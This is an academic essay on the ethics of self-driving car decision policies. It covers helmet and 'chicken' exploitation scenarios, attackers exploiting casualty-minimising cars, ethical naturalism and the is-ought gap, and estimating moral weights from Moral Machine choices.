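Suppose each year there are 1,000 ordinary motorcycle crashes, in which no car chooses a victim, and 10 cases in which a car must hit either a rider with a helmet or a rider without one. If 90 per cent of riders wear helmets, the ordinary crashes kill 900 × 0.3 + 100 × 0.6 = 330 people. If helmet use falls to 80 per cent, they kill 800 × 0.3 + 200 × 0.6 = 360.

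| What the fleet does | Helmet use | Deaths in ordinary crashes | Deaths in forced choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits riders without helmets | 90% | 330 | 6 | 336 |
| Hits riders with helmets, and nobody reacts | 90% | 330 | 3 | 333 |
| Hits riders with helmets, and helmet use falls | 80% | 360 | 3 | 363 |

Targeting helmeted riders saves three lives a year in the forced choices but causes 30 more deaths in ordinary crashes. Each percentage-point fall in helmet use causes three more deaths, so a fall of one point cancels the benefit. If the fall is any larger, a policy-level maximiser rejects the action that an act-level maximiser takes. Instead of targeting riders without helmets, the policy-level maximiser could have the fleet ignore helmets and choose at random, which would cause 4.5 deaths in the forced choices. Compared with that policy, targeting helmeted riders would be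 worse if helmet use fell by more than half a point.

It is uncertain whether helmet use would fall at all. On these figures, a rider who cared only about safety would keep the helmet. Riders with helmets suffer 270 deaths a year in ordinary crashes, and targeting adds three, or about 1 per cent. Taking the helmet off would avoid that added risk but double the risk of dying in an ordinary crash. Any fall in helmet use would have to come from riders who were already close to going without, resented the policy or overestimated its danger. Lin and Arfini and colleagues claim only that the incentive may reduce helmet use.

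The policy-level reply deals with how people adapt, but it leaves out fairness. If riders did not change their behaviour, a policy-level maximiser would go back to hitting helmeted riders. Lin's complaint that these riders were being penalised for their caution would be as strong as before.

### Playing chicken with a car that yields

Riders who stop wearing helmets would be protecting themselves, but other people might deliberately exploit the car. Arfini and colleagues describe the "Chicken Problem", which they credit to Lin. Two human drivers fill every lane of a bridge because they want to see a utilitarian self-driving car give way. They know it will swerve off the bridge to avoid a collision, and it does, killing the people inside.

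A utilitarian car would not always give way. Suppose each of the three vehicles carries one person and a collision would kill all three. Leaving the bridge causes one death. The expected number of deaths from staying is three times the chance that the other drivers hold their course, so the car should leave only if that chance is more than one in three. Drivers who want to live will probably turn aside if they doubt that the car will yield. But if the car's reputation makes them certain that it will, they have no reason to be ready to turn. A collision then becomes more likely if the car stays, which gives it more reason to leave.

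Milder versions are more likely in ordinary traffic. Lin expects some drivers to "game" a self-driving car by cutting in front of it, since they know it will brake or swerve. In the model in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), stopping is the self-driving car's best choice whatever a cyclist does, so the cyclist always rides on. The modelled cyclist gives way to a human driver about 94 per cent of the time. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* explains that if the chance of being hit is zero, even the prospect of a terrible injury does not lower the expected utility of stepping out. In the extreme case, known as the freezing robot problem, a car yields to everybody and makes no progress.

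These are predictions about rational road users, and real people vary. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. Each person played one of two economic games for a small sum of money, either with another person or with an artificial agent. In both games, a player can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner. The Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with people, and felt bad about exploiting people but not machines. The Japanese participants treated both alike, although the researchers had predicted that they too would exploit the machines. Online games are different from traffic, but the result suggests that the best policy for a fleet may vary between countries.

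Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested one remedy on a real vehicle. They asked 27 people to cross in front of it 20 times each, and limited its speed to 0.2 metres a second for safety. When a collision was possible, the vehicle randomly selected full or half speed every half-second, using probabilities from a game-theoretic model in which delay and collision both count as losses for each side. In the model's solution, the probability of yielding rises as the two get closer, but a small chance of not yielding always remains.

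Even a tiny chance that a car won't yield can influence people. Suppose a pedestrian would lose five seconds by waiting, and being hit would be as bad as losing a million seconds. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if that chance is below five in a million.

The pedestrians went first in 57 per cent of the conflicts. Their behaviour best fitted a model in which a collision was only as bad as losing three seconds, a figure that Soni and Fox call surprisingly small. The vehicle was very slow and carried an operator who could cut its power, so the pedestrians may have been avoiding an uncomfortably close approach more than an injury. The operator had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three incidents are not many, but they suggest that some people behave more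 aggressively when they know somebody will stop the vehicle.

A policy chosen to maximise welfare might therefore have cars occasionally refuse to yield. A planner that picks the best action at each time step cannot carry out this policy. Once a pedestrian is in the road, stopping almost always has the greatest expected welfare, so the planner will stop, and pedestrians can predict this. Constant recalculation lets the car adapt to circumstances but also makes it easy to exploit. The vehicle Soni and Fox used avoids this by drawing its actions from a strategy computed beforehand, though that strategy serves the vehicle's own interests rather than everybody's welfare.

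Committing a car in this way has a moral drawback, because it creates a small chance that the car will hit somebody it could have avoided. Soni and Fox suggest that invading the pedestrian's personal space with a close approach could replace the threat of a collision. Arfini and colleagues instead propose that manufacturers offer a range of policies within legal limits, so that other drivers could not tell from the outside which one a car was following. This proposal works only if some of the cars would stay on the bridge. It also conflicts with the single compulsory setting that Gogoll and Müller want.

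Act-level maximisation thus has a weakness, because it makes a car's behaviour predictable enough for others to exploit. But a car with an absolute rule against hitting pedestrians would be at least as easy to exploit, and so would a car that had learned from patient human drivers to yield. The weakness comes from yielding unconditionally, whatever the reason.

### Attackers who count on the car to save lives

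Dubljević also considers people who would exploit self-driving cars to kill, not just to cross the road first. In one example, five terrorists drive a truck into pedestrians and head-on towards self-driving cars. Each car can either hit the truck or swerve into a pedestrian. A car that minimises casualties would swerve, because hitting the truck would kill five people and swerving would kill one. The attackers could therefore use such cars to kill more pedestrians. Dubljević cites the 2016 attack in Nice, in which a man drove a 19-tonne truck into crowds for five minutes and killed 86 people.

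The case depends on how the car estimates harm. If a 1,500-kilogram car and a 19-tonne truck collide head-on, each travelling at 15 metres a second, the formula that Geisslinger and colleagues use gives a change in speed of about 27.8 metres a second for the car and only 2.2 for the truck. The attackers in the truck would probably survive, so an empty car that minimised expected harm would hit the truck. A car with two passengers would swerve into the pedestrian, because the passengers would probably die in a collision with the truck. The attackers could therefore exploit some cars but not others. NC State's version puts the five attackers in a car, where a collision is more likely to kill them.

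Even if a collision would kill all five attackers, comparing their deaths with the one death from swerving leaves out the attackers' later victims. Suppose that hitting the truck would end the attack, and that swerving would leave the attackers free to kill k more people. Hitting the truck then leads to 5 deaths and swerving to 1 + k. An algorithm that counts everyone affected hits the truck whenever k is greater than 4, even though it gives the attackers' lives full weight. Dubljević's utilitarian car fails because it counts only the deaths in the immediate encounter.

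Designers could add those victims to the calculation, for example by having cars warn one another about a truck that is ramming people. Dubljević proposes this for cars that use the ADC model, which combines evaluations of the agent, the deed and the consequences. Vehicles would carry transponders, like those that distinguish friendly from enemy aircraft, and the system would mark the truck as hostile. Attackers could try to fake these signals. In a footnote, Dubljević accepts that a more complex utilitarian algorithm might do better, but he knew of no work on one that took malicious intent seriously.

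A better forecast answers only part of the objection. If the street is nearly empty and k is only 2, hitting the truck causes five deaths and swerving causes three. A welfare-maximising car would therefore swerve, killing an innocent pedestrian to spare five murderers. A policy-level maximiser might still hit the truck, because a fleet known to block attackers could discourage attacks. But this deterrent is weak against attackers who expect to die anyway. Deterrence is also the wrong reason for anyone who thinks the car should protect the pedestrian whether or not this deters anybody.

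Designers could give the attackers' lives less weight, much as the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues discounts the risk to people who create danger. The car would still maximise a function, but no longer aggregate welfare, which counts everybody equally. Almost any consistent moral view can be written as a function to maximise if the function may include anything. Augmented utilitarianism, for example, uses a function that depends on more than the outcome.

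The reply that designers can add missing features therefore only partly succeeds. A welfare sum should already include the truck's next victims and the riders who give up their helmets, so a function that omits them measures welfare poorly. An attacker's intention and a rider's prudence, by contrast, affect the sum only through their consequences. A car that maximises welfare will ignore them whenever they do not change the total, however good its predictions are and whether it compares acts or policies. A utilitarian would consider this correct, so anyone who calls it rigid is assuming that intention and prudence matter in themselves.

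## Ethical naturalism and the step from facts to norms

Anyone who thinks that an attacker's intention matters in itself needs to explain where that norm comes from. Ethical naturalists look for its source in nature, and Arfini and colleagues base a scheme for regulating self-driving cars on Casebeer's version of ethical naturalism.

Casebeer (2001), in *Natural Ethical Facts*, sets naturalists two tasks. First, they must explain moral norms as part of nature, relying on the natural sciences for a provisional account of what nature contains. This rules out an ethics that relies on divine commands. Second, they must explain how people grasp these norms and come to follow them, using the best theories from the sciences of the mind rather than a moral sense unknown to psychology.

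Casebeer's own theory bases morality on the functions that evolution has given human beings, much as it gave the heart the function of pumping blood. On this view, people live well when they fulfil those functions. Some facts about function determine what a person ought to do, while others only narrow the options. Casebeer concludes, among other things, that people should form deep friendships and relieve suffering, and that societies should be liberal and democratic.

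Arfini and colleagues use a looser version, in which a community's norms emerge from social usefulness, circumstances, and compromises between what its members want and what they can do. They argue that this is not relativism, because the account rests on evolutionary biology, psychology and cognitive science and changes as those sciences do. That reply is incomplete, because scientists could fully explain why two countries have different norms about sparing the young without showing that either country is right.

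### Why not one theory, or a vote?

Arfini and colleagues reject utilitarianism as the only basis for a car's decisions, partly because it would penalise riders who wear helmets. They also argue that buyers may avoid a car that would sacrifice its passengers, who could be the buyers' own children, even if it were much safer than an ordinary car.

Arfini and colleagues think deontology alone fares no better. A rule that cars must always protect their passengers, which they report Mercedes has endorsed, would direct harm at people outside the car, however many there were. They expect whole communities to keep such cars off their streets. A rule against harming people who obey the law would expose a cyclist to harm because of a trivial offence unrelated to the crash.

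Third, they criticise purely descriptive methods, which take the car's ethics from what people say or do. Their example is the Moral Machine, whose participants were self-selected and mostly young and comfortable with technology. Participants judged a fixed list of scenarios that left out many plausible ones, and they chose between victims by age, sex, body shape and apparent wealth.

A better survey could fix the problems with the sample and the scenarios, but it would not answer Arfini and colleagues' objection to letting a majority choose the victims. Answering that objection requires a moral standard from outside the survey.

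### Regulators, manufacturers and buyers

Arfini and colleagues propose dividing the decisions among three levels. At the top, each country regulates self-driving cars, and supranational bodies harmonise the rules across a region. They imagine a European Safety Council with members from national governments, European institutions and other interested groups. Some rules would still differ between countries. Germany forbids cars to choose victims by age, for example, while another country might let them give children extra protection.

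Within those rules, each manufacturer develops its own ethical policies, either as a short list or as a function with adjustable parameters. An independent committee of experts and interested groups, guided by international declarations, must approve each new model. Manufacturers must also explain the risks in enough detail for buyers to give informed consent. Arfini and colleagues want some social form of consent for pedestrians too, but don't describe how it would work.

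Buyers then choose from the approved policies. Before the purchase, they take an interactive test, perhaps in virtual reality, and a trained person analyses their decisions and reports back. They can then revise their choices at leisure. The test should include both rapid and slow decisions, because the two can differ. Arfini and colleagues cite a study in which utilitarian choices prevailed only narrowly when there was no emergency but dominated when there was one. A buyer's rapid and slow decisions could therefore reflect different values, and somebody would have to decide which the car should follow.

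The choice takes the form of an insurance policy. A "slightly selfish" policy raises the premium, and regulators limit how selfish a policy rich owners can choose. The owner may be liable for a crash even when somebody else is in the car, because the car was following the policy the owner chose. The manufacturer, which supplied the policy, may share the liability or bear all of it. It must also give the authorities the data they need to reconstruct the crash. After the cars go on sale, regulators monitor them much as they monitor new medicines.

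A slightly selfish policy could make a car protect its passenger by putting someone else at greater risk. Suppose that staying in lane gives the passenger a 50 per cent chance of dying, while swerving instead gives the driver of another car a 55 per cent chance. The car stays in its lane if the policy counts both people equally. But if the passenger gets 1.2 times the weight, the passenger's risk counts as 0.60 against the other driver's 0.55, so the car swerves. The owner paid a higher premium for this policy, but the other driver had no say in it.

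### Whether naturalism requires this scheme

Arfini and colleagues claim that national regulation follows directly from naturalism, because naturalists recognise that countries differ in law and culture. But the norm that each country should write its own rules does not follow from the fact of these differences without another premise, such as that governments should respect local moral opinion. Arfini and colleagues then call for harmonisation because conflicting rules within a region would be impractical, a reason that any school of ethics could accept.

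The case for letting buyers choose depends even less on naturalism. Arfini and colleagues say that users have a right to decide how their cars behave, within moral limits, and that the scheme avoids paternalism. Those are claims about autonomy, which a Kantian who rejected naturalism could also make.

A naturalist could accept the three-level scheme or reject it entirely. Ethical naturalism is a theory of what moral facts are, and utilitarianism is a theory of which actions are right, so a person can hold both. Someone who thinks that goodness is whatever promotes human welfare could support the single compulsory setting that Gogoll and Müller defend. Casebeer's theory offers the scheme some support because it treats some variety in "experiments in living" as good, but it doesn't single out insurance policies as the place for them.

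Arfini and colleagues expect the variety of policies to prevent the Chicken Problem because the drivers who block the bridge can't predict what a car will do. This requires the policies to make cars behave differently. But they also write that buyers can modify only the insurance policy, not the car's "ethical setting", and they reject an "Ethical Knob" that would let passengers adjust it. They most likely mean that buyers choose once, from an approved list, and cannot change the car's ethics on the road.

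On that reading the policies would differ in practice, and blocking the bridge would be risky. If one car in ten would hold its course, drivers who refused to turn aside would have a 10 per cent chance of a head-on collision. But higher premiums would make such cars rarer, and if each manufacturer had its own range of policies, other drivers could partly infer a car's policy from its make.

The scheme does less to prevent pedestrians from exploiting a car's caution, because Arfini and colleagues want pedestrians to have special protection whatever the owner's policy.

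### Hume's gap

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume remarked that writers on morality move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how the second could follow from the first. This is the is-ought gap. Against a naturalistic approach to self-driving cars, the objection could run like this:

1. In a survey, 80 per cent of drivers say that a car may cross double yellow lines to pass a cyclist.
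2. This is a fact about drivers' opinions, so it is not a normative statement, meaning one that guides action.
3. No valid argument leads from non-normative premises alone to a normative conclusion of the relevant kind.
4. So the survey alone does not establish that a car may cross the lines.

The second step is easy to overlook because the survey is about morality, but "many people find deception to be unethical" describes people, and it can be true even if deception is sometimes fine. The third step is a principle from the philosopher Daniel Singer, which *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) adopts as a modest version of the is-ought gap.

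John Searle tried to derive an "ought" from an "is" using the example of a promise. Jones says, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." Searle argued that Jones has therefore made a promise, has undertaken an obligation, and ought to pay. Critics replied, as Casebeer recounts, that the argument assumes without saying so that people ought to take part in the institution of promising. An engineer makes a similar unstated assumption, that the car ought to obey the law, when reasoning that the car ought not to cross double yellow lines because the law forbids it.

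Adding a normative premise to the survey findings, such as that machines ought to reflect the values people are observed to have, makes the argument valid. But Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, find this premise unacceptable because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised slavery. Developers could keep bad behaviour out of the training data, but they would then be relying on their own principles, rather than on observed values, to decide what is ethical.

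Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They suggest that it would have learned to jostle on a crowded New York street and become a "demon wheelchair". The real wheelchair behaved well because its designers had chosen well-behaved people for it to copy. A company makes the same kind of choice when it trains a car on recordings of careful drivers.

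Hume's gap between facts and norms is a problem for every approach to programming a car. Crash records can show how likely a collision at a given speed is to cause a serious injury, but not that a car ought to minimise injuries. The designer of an aggregate-welfare algorithm supplies that premise, and the designer of a naturalistic one has to supply a premise about whose judgements count and why.

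Secular Frontier's *Charles Pidgen on the So-Called “Naturalistic Fallacy” in Meta-Ethics* explains that the philosopher Charles Pigden traces the gap between facts and norms to a general feature of logic. A valid argument cannot reach a conclusion about species from premises that never mention species, yet nobody infers that facts about species belong to a separate realm. The gap likewise does not show that moral facts lie outside nature.

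### Moore's open question

Hume's gap is often called the "naturalistic fallacy", and Kim and colleagues use the phrase in that sense. G. E. Moore, who coined it in *Principia Ethica* (1903), used it for a different mistake, that of identifying goodness with something else, such as pleasure. PhilPapers' *the naturalistic fallacy* separates three things: the attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is", the claim that moral concepts can be defined in natural terms, and the claim that moral properties are identical with natural ones.

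Suppose a naturalist proposes that for a driving convention to be good is simply for it to sustain cooperation between road users. In one town, cyclists always pull over for cars, and the convention works smoothly because everyone follows it. Someone who knows this can still ask whether the convention is good. By contrast, nobody who understands the words can wonder whether an unmarried man is a bachelor. Moore concluded from such open questions that goodness is not the same property as cooperation, or any other natural property.

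The usual reply is that two words can refer to the same thing without having the same meaning. *Moral Naturalism* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of "water" and "H₂O", which name one substance. Chemists had to discover this, so people who knew what "water" meant could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O. A question can therefore be open even when the answer is yes. William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore had also assumed what he needed to prove, since the question about a proposed definition is open only if the two terms do not already mean the same thing. Casebeer adds that Moore admitted, in a preface published posthumously, to having confused the claim that goodness cannot be analysed in one particular way with the claim that it cannot be analysed at all.

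If naturalists can answer Moore, they can also bridge Hume's gap between facts and norms. The identity between goodness and some natural property would serve as the missing premise, and observation could supply the others. Casebeer argues along these lines, drawing on W. V. O. Quine's view that all beliefs form a single web that experience can revise. A theory of the good would then have to fit with other theories and with experience, as any scientific theory must.

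On this view, a survey of what people want would not settle what is right. Casebeer insists that no sensible naturalist infers that something is good because it exists, and borrows John Dewey's distinction between the desired and the desirable. A person may want dessert and still be better off without it. In traffic, a survey might find that drivers want to pass cyclists closely. Whether passing closely is desirable would depend on how well people fare when it is allowed and when it is forbidden, which a survey of wishes does not measure.

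Moore's modern successors now focus on motivation rather than meaning. McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, writes that the most influential defences of Moore's argument rely on the practical role of ethical concepts when people deliberate. If "good" just means "sustains cooperation", an engineer may accept that cyclists pulling over is good and still ask why the car should require it. Some naturalists reply that moral facts need not give everyone a reason to act, which their critics see as giving up on morality.

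### Principles first, observation second

Kim and colleagues avoid the gap between facts and norms by deriving their principles from the logic of acting for reasons rather than from observation. If certain reasons justify an action for one person, consistency requires that they justify it for anyone they apply to. From this they obtain three conditions for an action. Everyone with the same reasons must be able to act in the same way, the action must produce at least as much expected utility as any other permissible action, and it must not interfere with other people's ethical plans without their consent.

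Each principle produces a "test proposition" about the proposed action, and the action is ethical only if that proposition is true. Observation settles whether it is true and has no other role. For the first condition, which they call the generalisation principle, the test has this form:

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

C(a) stands for agent a's reasons and A(a) for the action. The arrow ⇒ₐ means that a takes the reasons to justify the action, P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". In words, the agent must be able to believe that everyone could act on these reasons while the reasons still held.

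Kim and colleagues apply this to an ambulance whose driver, or software designer, plans to use the siren and lights whenever they would shorten the trip. The test proposition is that sirens would still save time if every ambulance used them on every trip, emergency or not. If researchers found that other drivers would start to ignore sirens, the proposition would be false and the plan unethical. Researchers would need to study how those drivers would react, but would not need to ask them whether the plan is right.

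The result depends on how the designer describes the reasons. Suppose the car stuck behind a cyclist is designed to cross the double yellow lines whenever this would save time. On a busy road this plan fails, because if every car followed it, the oncoming lane would fill with overtaking cars and crossing would no longer save time. Every car could follow a plan to cross only when the oncoming lane is visibly clear, since each would wait whenever it was not. Kim and colleagues require the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the action. Software that follows written rules can include such reasons explicitly, but a neural network that maps images to steering angles does not list any. Kim and colleagues accept that the part of the system that makes ethical decisions must be rule-based.

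Their utility principle uses public opinion differently from a survey-based approach. Opinions matter because they affect what other drivers will do, and therefore the consequences of a manoeuvre. In some places, drivers think it wrong to pull out of a side street without waiting for a gap in the traffic, while in others they expect it and make room. To take invented figures, suppose waiting takes 20 seconds and a serious injury counts as ten million lost minutes. If nobody expects the car to pull out, the risk of such an injury might be one in 100,000, an expected loss of 100 minutes, so the car should wait. If everybody expects it, the risk might be one in 100 million, an expected loss of six seconds, so the car should go.

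The autonomy principle is harder to apply to risk. Kim and colleagues consider another case, in which a pedestrian dashes in front of a car that has a second car close behind it. Braking might cause a rear-end crash, but failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. They conclude that the car must brake. Braking is consistent with the following driver's plans because that driver might escape unhurt, "even if this is improbable", whereas carrying on is not consistent with the pedestrian's plans.

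Taken literally, this test separates certain harm from every lesser risk. Braking would pass even if it had a 90 per cent chance of killing the following driver. Carrying on would also pass if the pedestrian had even a small chance of escaping, and the choice between the two would then depend on the utility principle. Since a self-driving car's predictions are hardly ever certain, nearly all its choices would depend on that principle. In ordinary traffic the method would therefore behave much like an aggregate-welfare algorithm with a generalisation test attached.

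Kim and colleagues do not claim to have proved their principles and refer readers to the philosophical literature for the arguments. They also concede that the reasoning behind the utility principle might instead support doing the best for whoever is worst off, which would make the car behave differently. Casebeer thinks that Kantian ethics makes psychologically unrealistic demands and is at best a useful rule of thumb. The method keeps facts and norms apart, but someone who rejects its starting point has no reason to accept its verdicts.

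### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium begins with the moral judgements people already hold. Königs (2022) explains in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars* that these include "considered judgments at all levels of generality", from opinions about particular situations to first principles. Each has some initial credibility. When two conflict, people revise the one they find less credible, and they continue until their judgements are coherent.

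Suppose people believe that a car should always obey traffic law, but also that it may cross double yellow lines to pass a cyclist on an empty road. They might revise the principle so that a car may break a traffic rule when doing so exposes nobody to the danger the rule exists to prevent. The new principle would let the car run a red light at a deserted junction at night. If people find that unacceptable, they must either narrow the principle again, perhaps because drivers need to rely on signals absolutely, or give up their objection.

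Hume's gap does not block this process, because its premises already include moral judgements. A survey can show which judgements people hold, but it does not settle which of them the process will keep. If a majority preferred cars to spare the wealthy, that preference would have to be weighed against the general conviction that wealth does not affect the value of a life. This gives Arfini and colleagues a better explanation of why a majority could be wrong about whom a car should hit than their account of how norms emerge does.

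The method depends on the quality of the judgements that go into it, and a community with consistent prejudices could reach a coherent equilibrium. Choosing judges carefully may not help much. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which professional ethicists' intuitions were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as lay people's.

### What intuitions about trolleys can teach designers

Königs thinks that intuitions about who should die in a particular crash dilemma should carry little or no weight. The argument starts from two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, and most people find this permissible. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person off a bridge into the trolley's path, and most people find this wrong. Yet the cases do not seem to differ in any morally relevant way, since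 one person dies to save five in both.

An "optimistic" solution would find a morally important difference that explains the intuitions. Königs accepts that this would help designers. For example, if it mattered whether a death is intended or merely foreseen, it would be worse for a car to hit somebody to slow itself down than to hit somebody while avoiding a lorry.

Crash dilemmas differ from trolley cases in their uncertainty, and also because other people react, the situations recur, and many people take part in the decision long beforehand. Because of these differences, designers usually can't apply the verdict on a trolley case to a crash, but a valid principle could still apply to both.

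Philosophers have looked for such a difference for decades without agreeing on one. An experiment by the psychologist Joshua Greene makes the search look even less promising. Most people reject pushing the heavy person off the bridge, but a majority accept dropping the same person onto the track through a switch-operated trapdoor. Königs finds it extremely hard to imagine a moral difference between a push and a trapdoor, and favours a "pessimistic" solution, on which these intuitions respond to features that don't matter morally. Since crash dilemmas closely resemble trolley cases, intuitions about them are suspect too, and the results of the Moral Machine are a doubtful moral guide.

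One objection is that trolley cases mislead people because they are artificial, and that realistic crash scenarios would produce better intuitions. Königs replies that nobody has shown that the artificiality is what misleads people. Realistic scenarios would also add risk and strategic behaviour, which people reason about badly.

A second objection is that general moral beliefs may only summarize many intuitions about cases, so designers who rely on those beliefs would still be relying on intuitions. Königs answers that dilemmas about sacrificing people could supply only a tiny fraction of those intuitions, and that the reliability of the rest is not in question.

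Designers should therefore work from more general judgements. Königs suggests that killing is worse than injuring, that people in cars must not shift risk onto cyclists and pedestrians, and that hitting another motorist is more acceptable than hitting somebody at a pavement café. Another suggestion is that killing a person who has broken a traffic rule is more permissible than killing someone who has not. Arfini and colleagues dismiss a similar idea because the offence might be trivial, so general judgements can be as controversial as intuitions about cases.

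They also lack numbers. An engineer cannot tell from "more permissible" whether a car should hit two pedestrians who are crossing against a red light or one who is waiting on the pavement. Königs acknowledges that applying such principles takes skill and judgement, but a planner needs a moral weight, and somebody has to set it by considering particular cases. This brings back the intuitions Königs wanted to exclude.

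Königs also limits his argument to dilemmas about sacrificing people, and allows that intuitions in areas of morality further from these dilemmas may deserve considerable trust. Judgements about waiting behind a cyclist or giving way at a junction are plausible candidates, because drivers make them every day and see some of the results, whereas they have no such experience with sacrificial dilemmas. But these everyday judgements also involve small probabilities of serious harm, so Königs's remark that people handle risk badly applies to them too.

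## Estimating moral weights from choices in crash dilemmas

People find it hard to say how many traffic offences are as bad as a death, but a self-driving car's planning software needs a number. Researchers can estimate one by showing people pairs of outcomes, asking which they would choose, and calculating the weights that best explain the answers.

### From choices to weights

Each option first gets a score, which is the weighted sum of its features:

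U(j) = w₁·x₁(j) + w₂·x₂(j) + … + wₖ·xₖ(j)

Here x₁(j) is the amount of the first feature in option j, such as the number of deaths, and w₁ is the moral weight of that feature. A logit model turns the scores into the probability that a person chooses option j:

P(j) = exp(U(j)) ÷ Σ exp(U(m)), summed over every option m on offer

With only two options, A and B, this becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

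P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−[U(A) − U(B)]))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and the probability approaches 100 per cent as A's lead grows.

This example uses invented figures to calculate moral weights from people's choices. Suppose a car must kill either two pedestrians or one, without breaking the law in either case, and 73 per cent of people choose the single death. The log odds of that choice are ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27) = 0.99, so each death has a weight of −0.99. In a second dilemma, the car can stay in its lane and kill two people or illegally mount the pavement and kill one, and only 57 per cent choose the single death. The log odds fall to 0.28, and the drop of 0.71 is the penalty for breaking the law, equivalent to about 0.7 of a death. The same weights can be used to predict choices in new dilemmas. If staying in lane would kill three people and mounting the pavement would kill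 one, the log odds of choosing the pavement would be 2 × 0.99 − 0.71 = 1.27, so we would expect 78 per cent of people to choose it.

Real answers never fit this neatly, so researchers look for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. If people answer inconsistently, all the weights shrink towards zero, but the ratios between them can stay the same. A car that takes the option with the highest score uses only the ratios, so it will do the same thing whether the model predicts that 51 or 99 per cent of people would agree.

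### Approving of a car and buying it

Early surveys collected ratings instead of estimating weights, and the results depended heavily on the question. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, reported six online surveys from 2015, in which American participants received 25 cents each. In a survey of 182 people, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, of 451 people, average approval was 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save one pedestrian, and it rose with the number saved. In a third, 259 people imagined being in the car, in some cases with a family member. They rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the scale even with a relative aboard.

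The people in the third survey also rated how likely they were to buy such a car. The median was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In the final survey, of 393 people, the median was 21 for a car that the government required to minimise casualties and 59 for an unregulated car. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that regulation might delay a safer technology and so cause more deaths than it prevented, though they warned that these opinions might not last. The finding applies less directly to driverless taxis, whose passengers don't buy the car.

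Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, deny that the cars people think moral conflict with the cars they want. They argue that most people think a parent may refuse to divert a trolley from five strangers onto the parent's own four children, so a car that protects the family inside it could be both moral and popular. Participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' survey with the imagined relative still leaned towards the sacrifice, which counts against this argument. But people can think a sacrifice is the more moral choice without thinking that anyone has a duty to make it, and Bonnefon and colleagues did not separate the two judgements.

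Bonnefon and colleagues also surveyed 376 people, who rated self-sacrifice as about equally moral for self-driving cars and human drivers but were more willing to have the law enforce it for cars. Average support for enforcement was still below the midpoint of the scale. Powell, Cheng and Waldmann made a similar comparison in *How should autonomous vehicles behave in moral dilemmas?* and concluded that people's judgements reflect abstract moral principles. The researchers wanted cars to follow principles that match human judgement and are also ethically defensible.

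### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine website opened in June 2016. As Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, visitors saw a self-driving car about to kill one of two groups, each with one to five members, and chose which group it should spare. A session consisted of 13 dilemmas, 12 of them drawn from about 26 million possible combinations. By the time of the 2018 paper, 2.3 million people had made 39.61 million decisions.

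Awad and colleagues reported differences in probability rather than logit weights. For age, the difference is the probability of sparing the young minus the probability of sparing the old, averaged over all the other features. A difference of 0.49 means that people spared the young about 74.5 per cent of the time when a young group faced an old one. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine differences, and the last column converts them in the same way.

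| Preference | Difference in probability | How often people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
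| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

Participants gave passengers no priority over pedestrians, which fits the moral ratings in the earlier surveys but not the answers about buying a car.

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The "Western" cluster covers North America and much of Europe. The "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The "Southern" cluster, mainly Latin America and places with French influence, had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people. People in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more, and people in countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

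The participants chose to visit the website, so they are not a representative sample of their countries. Awad and colleagues accept this and say that policymakers should not treat the results as the final word. They defend the data by noting that countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers more similar to those of Americans (a correlation of 0.49). This is good evidence that the answers are not noise, but it does not show that the estimated strength of the preferences is accurate, because visitors in every country could share the same bias without changing the pattern between countries.

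The features that researchers choose to vary also limit the results. Furey and Hill object that the Moral Machine leaves out cases that elicit non-utilitarian intuitions, such as a choice between hitting a driver who wears a seatbelt and one who does not. The preference for lawful pedestrians shows that the experiment captured some non-utilitarian judgements, but more data cannot produce a weight for seatbelt use if the dilemmas don't vary it. Furey and Hill also report that some of their relatives took a character with a medical symbol for a doctor and others took it for a patient.

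### Adding a third option

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose one group or the other. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray argue that this forced choice created much of the apparent preference for treating people unequally. Paulo and colleagues report that, in a study of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, 96.1 per cent of those with two options preferred a car that saved children over the elderly. Of those who could also choose to treat both equally, 77.3 per cent did so and 22.2 per cent preferred to save the children first.

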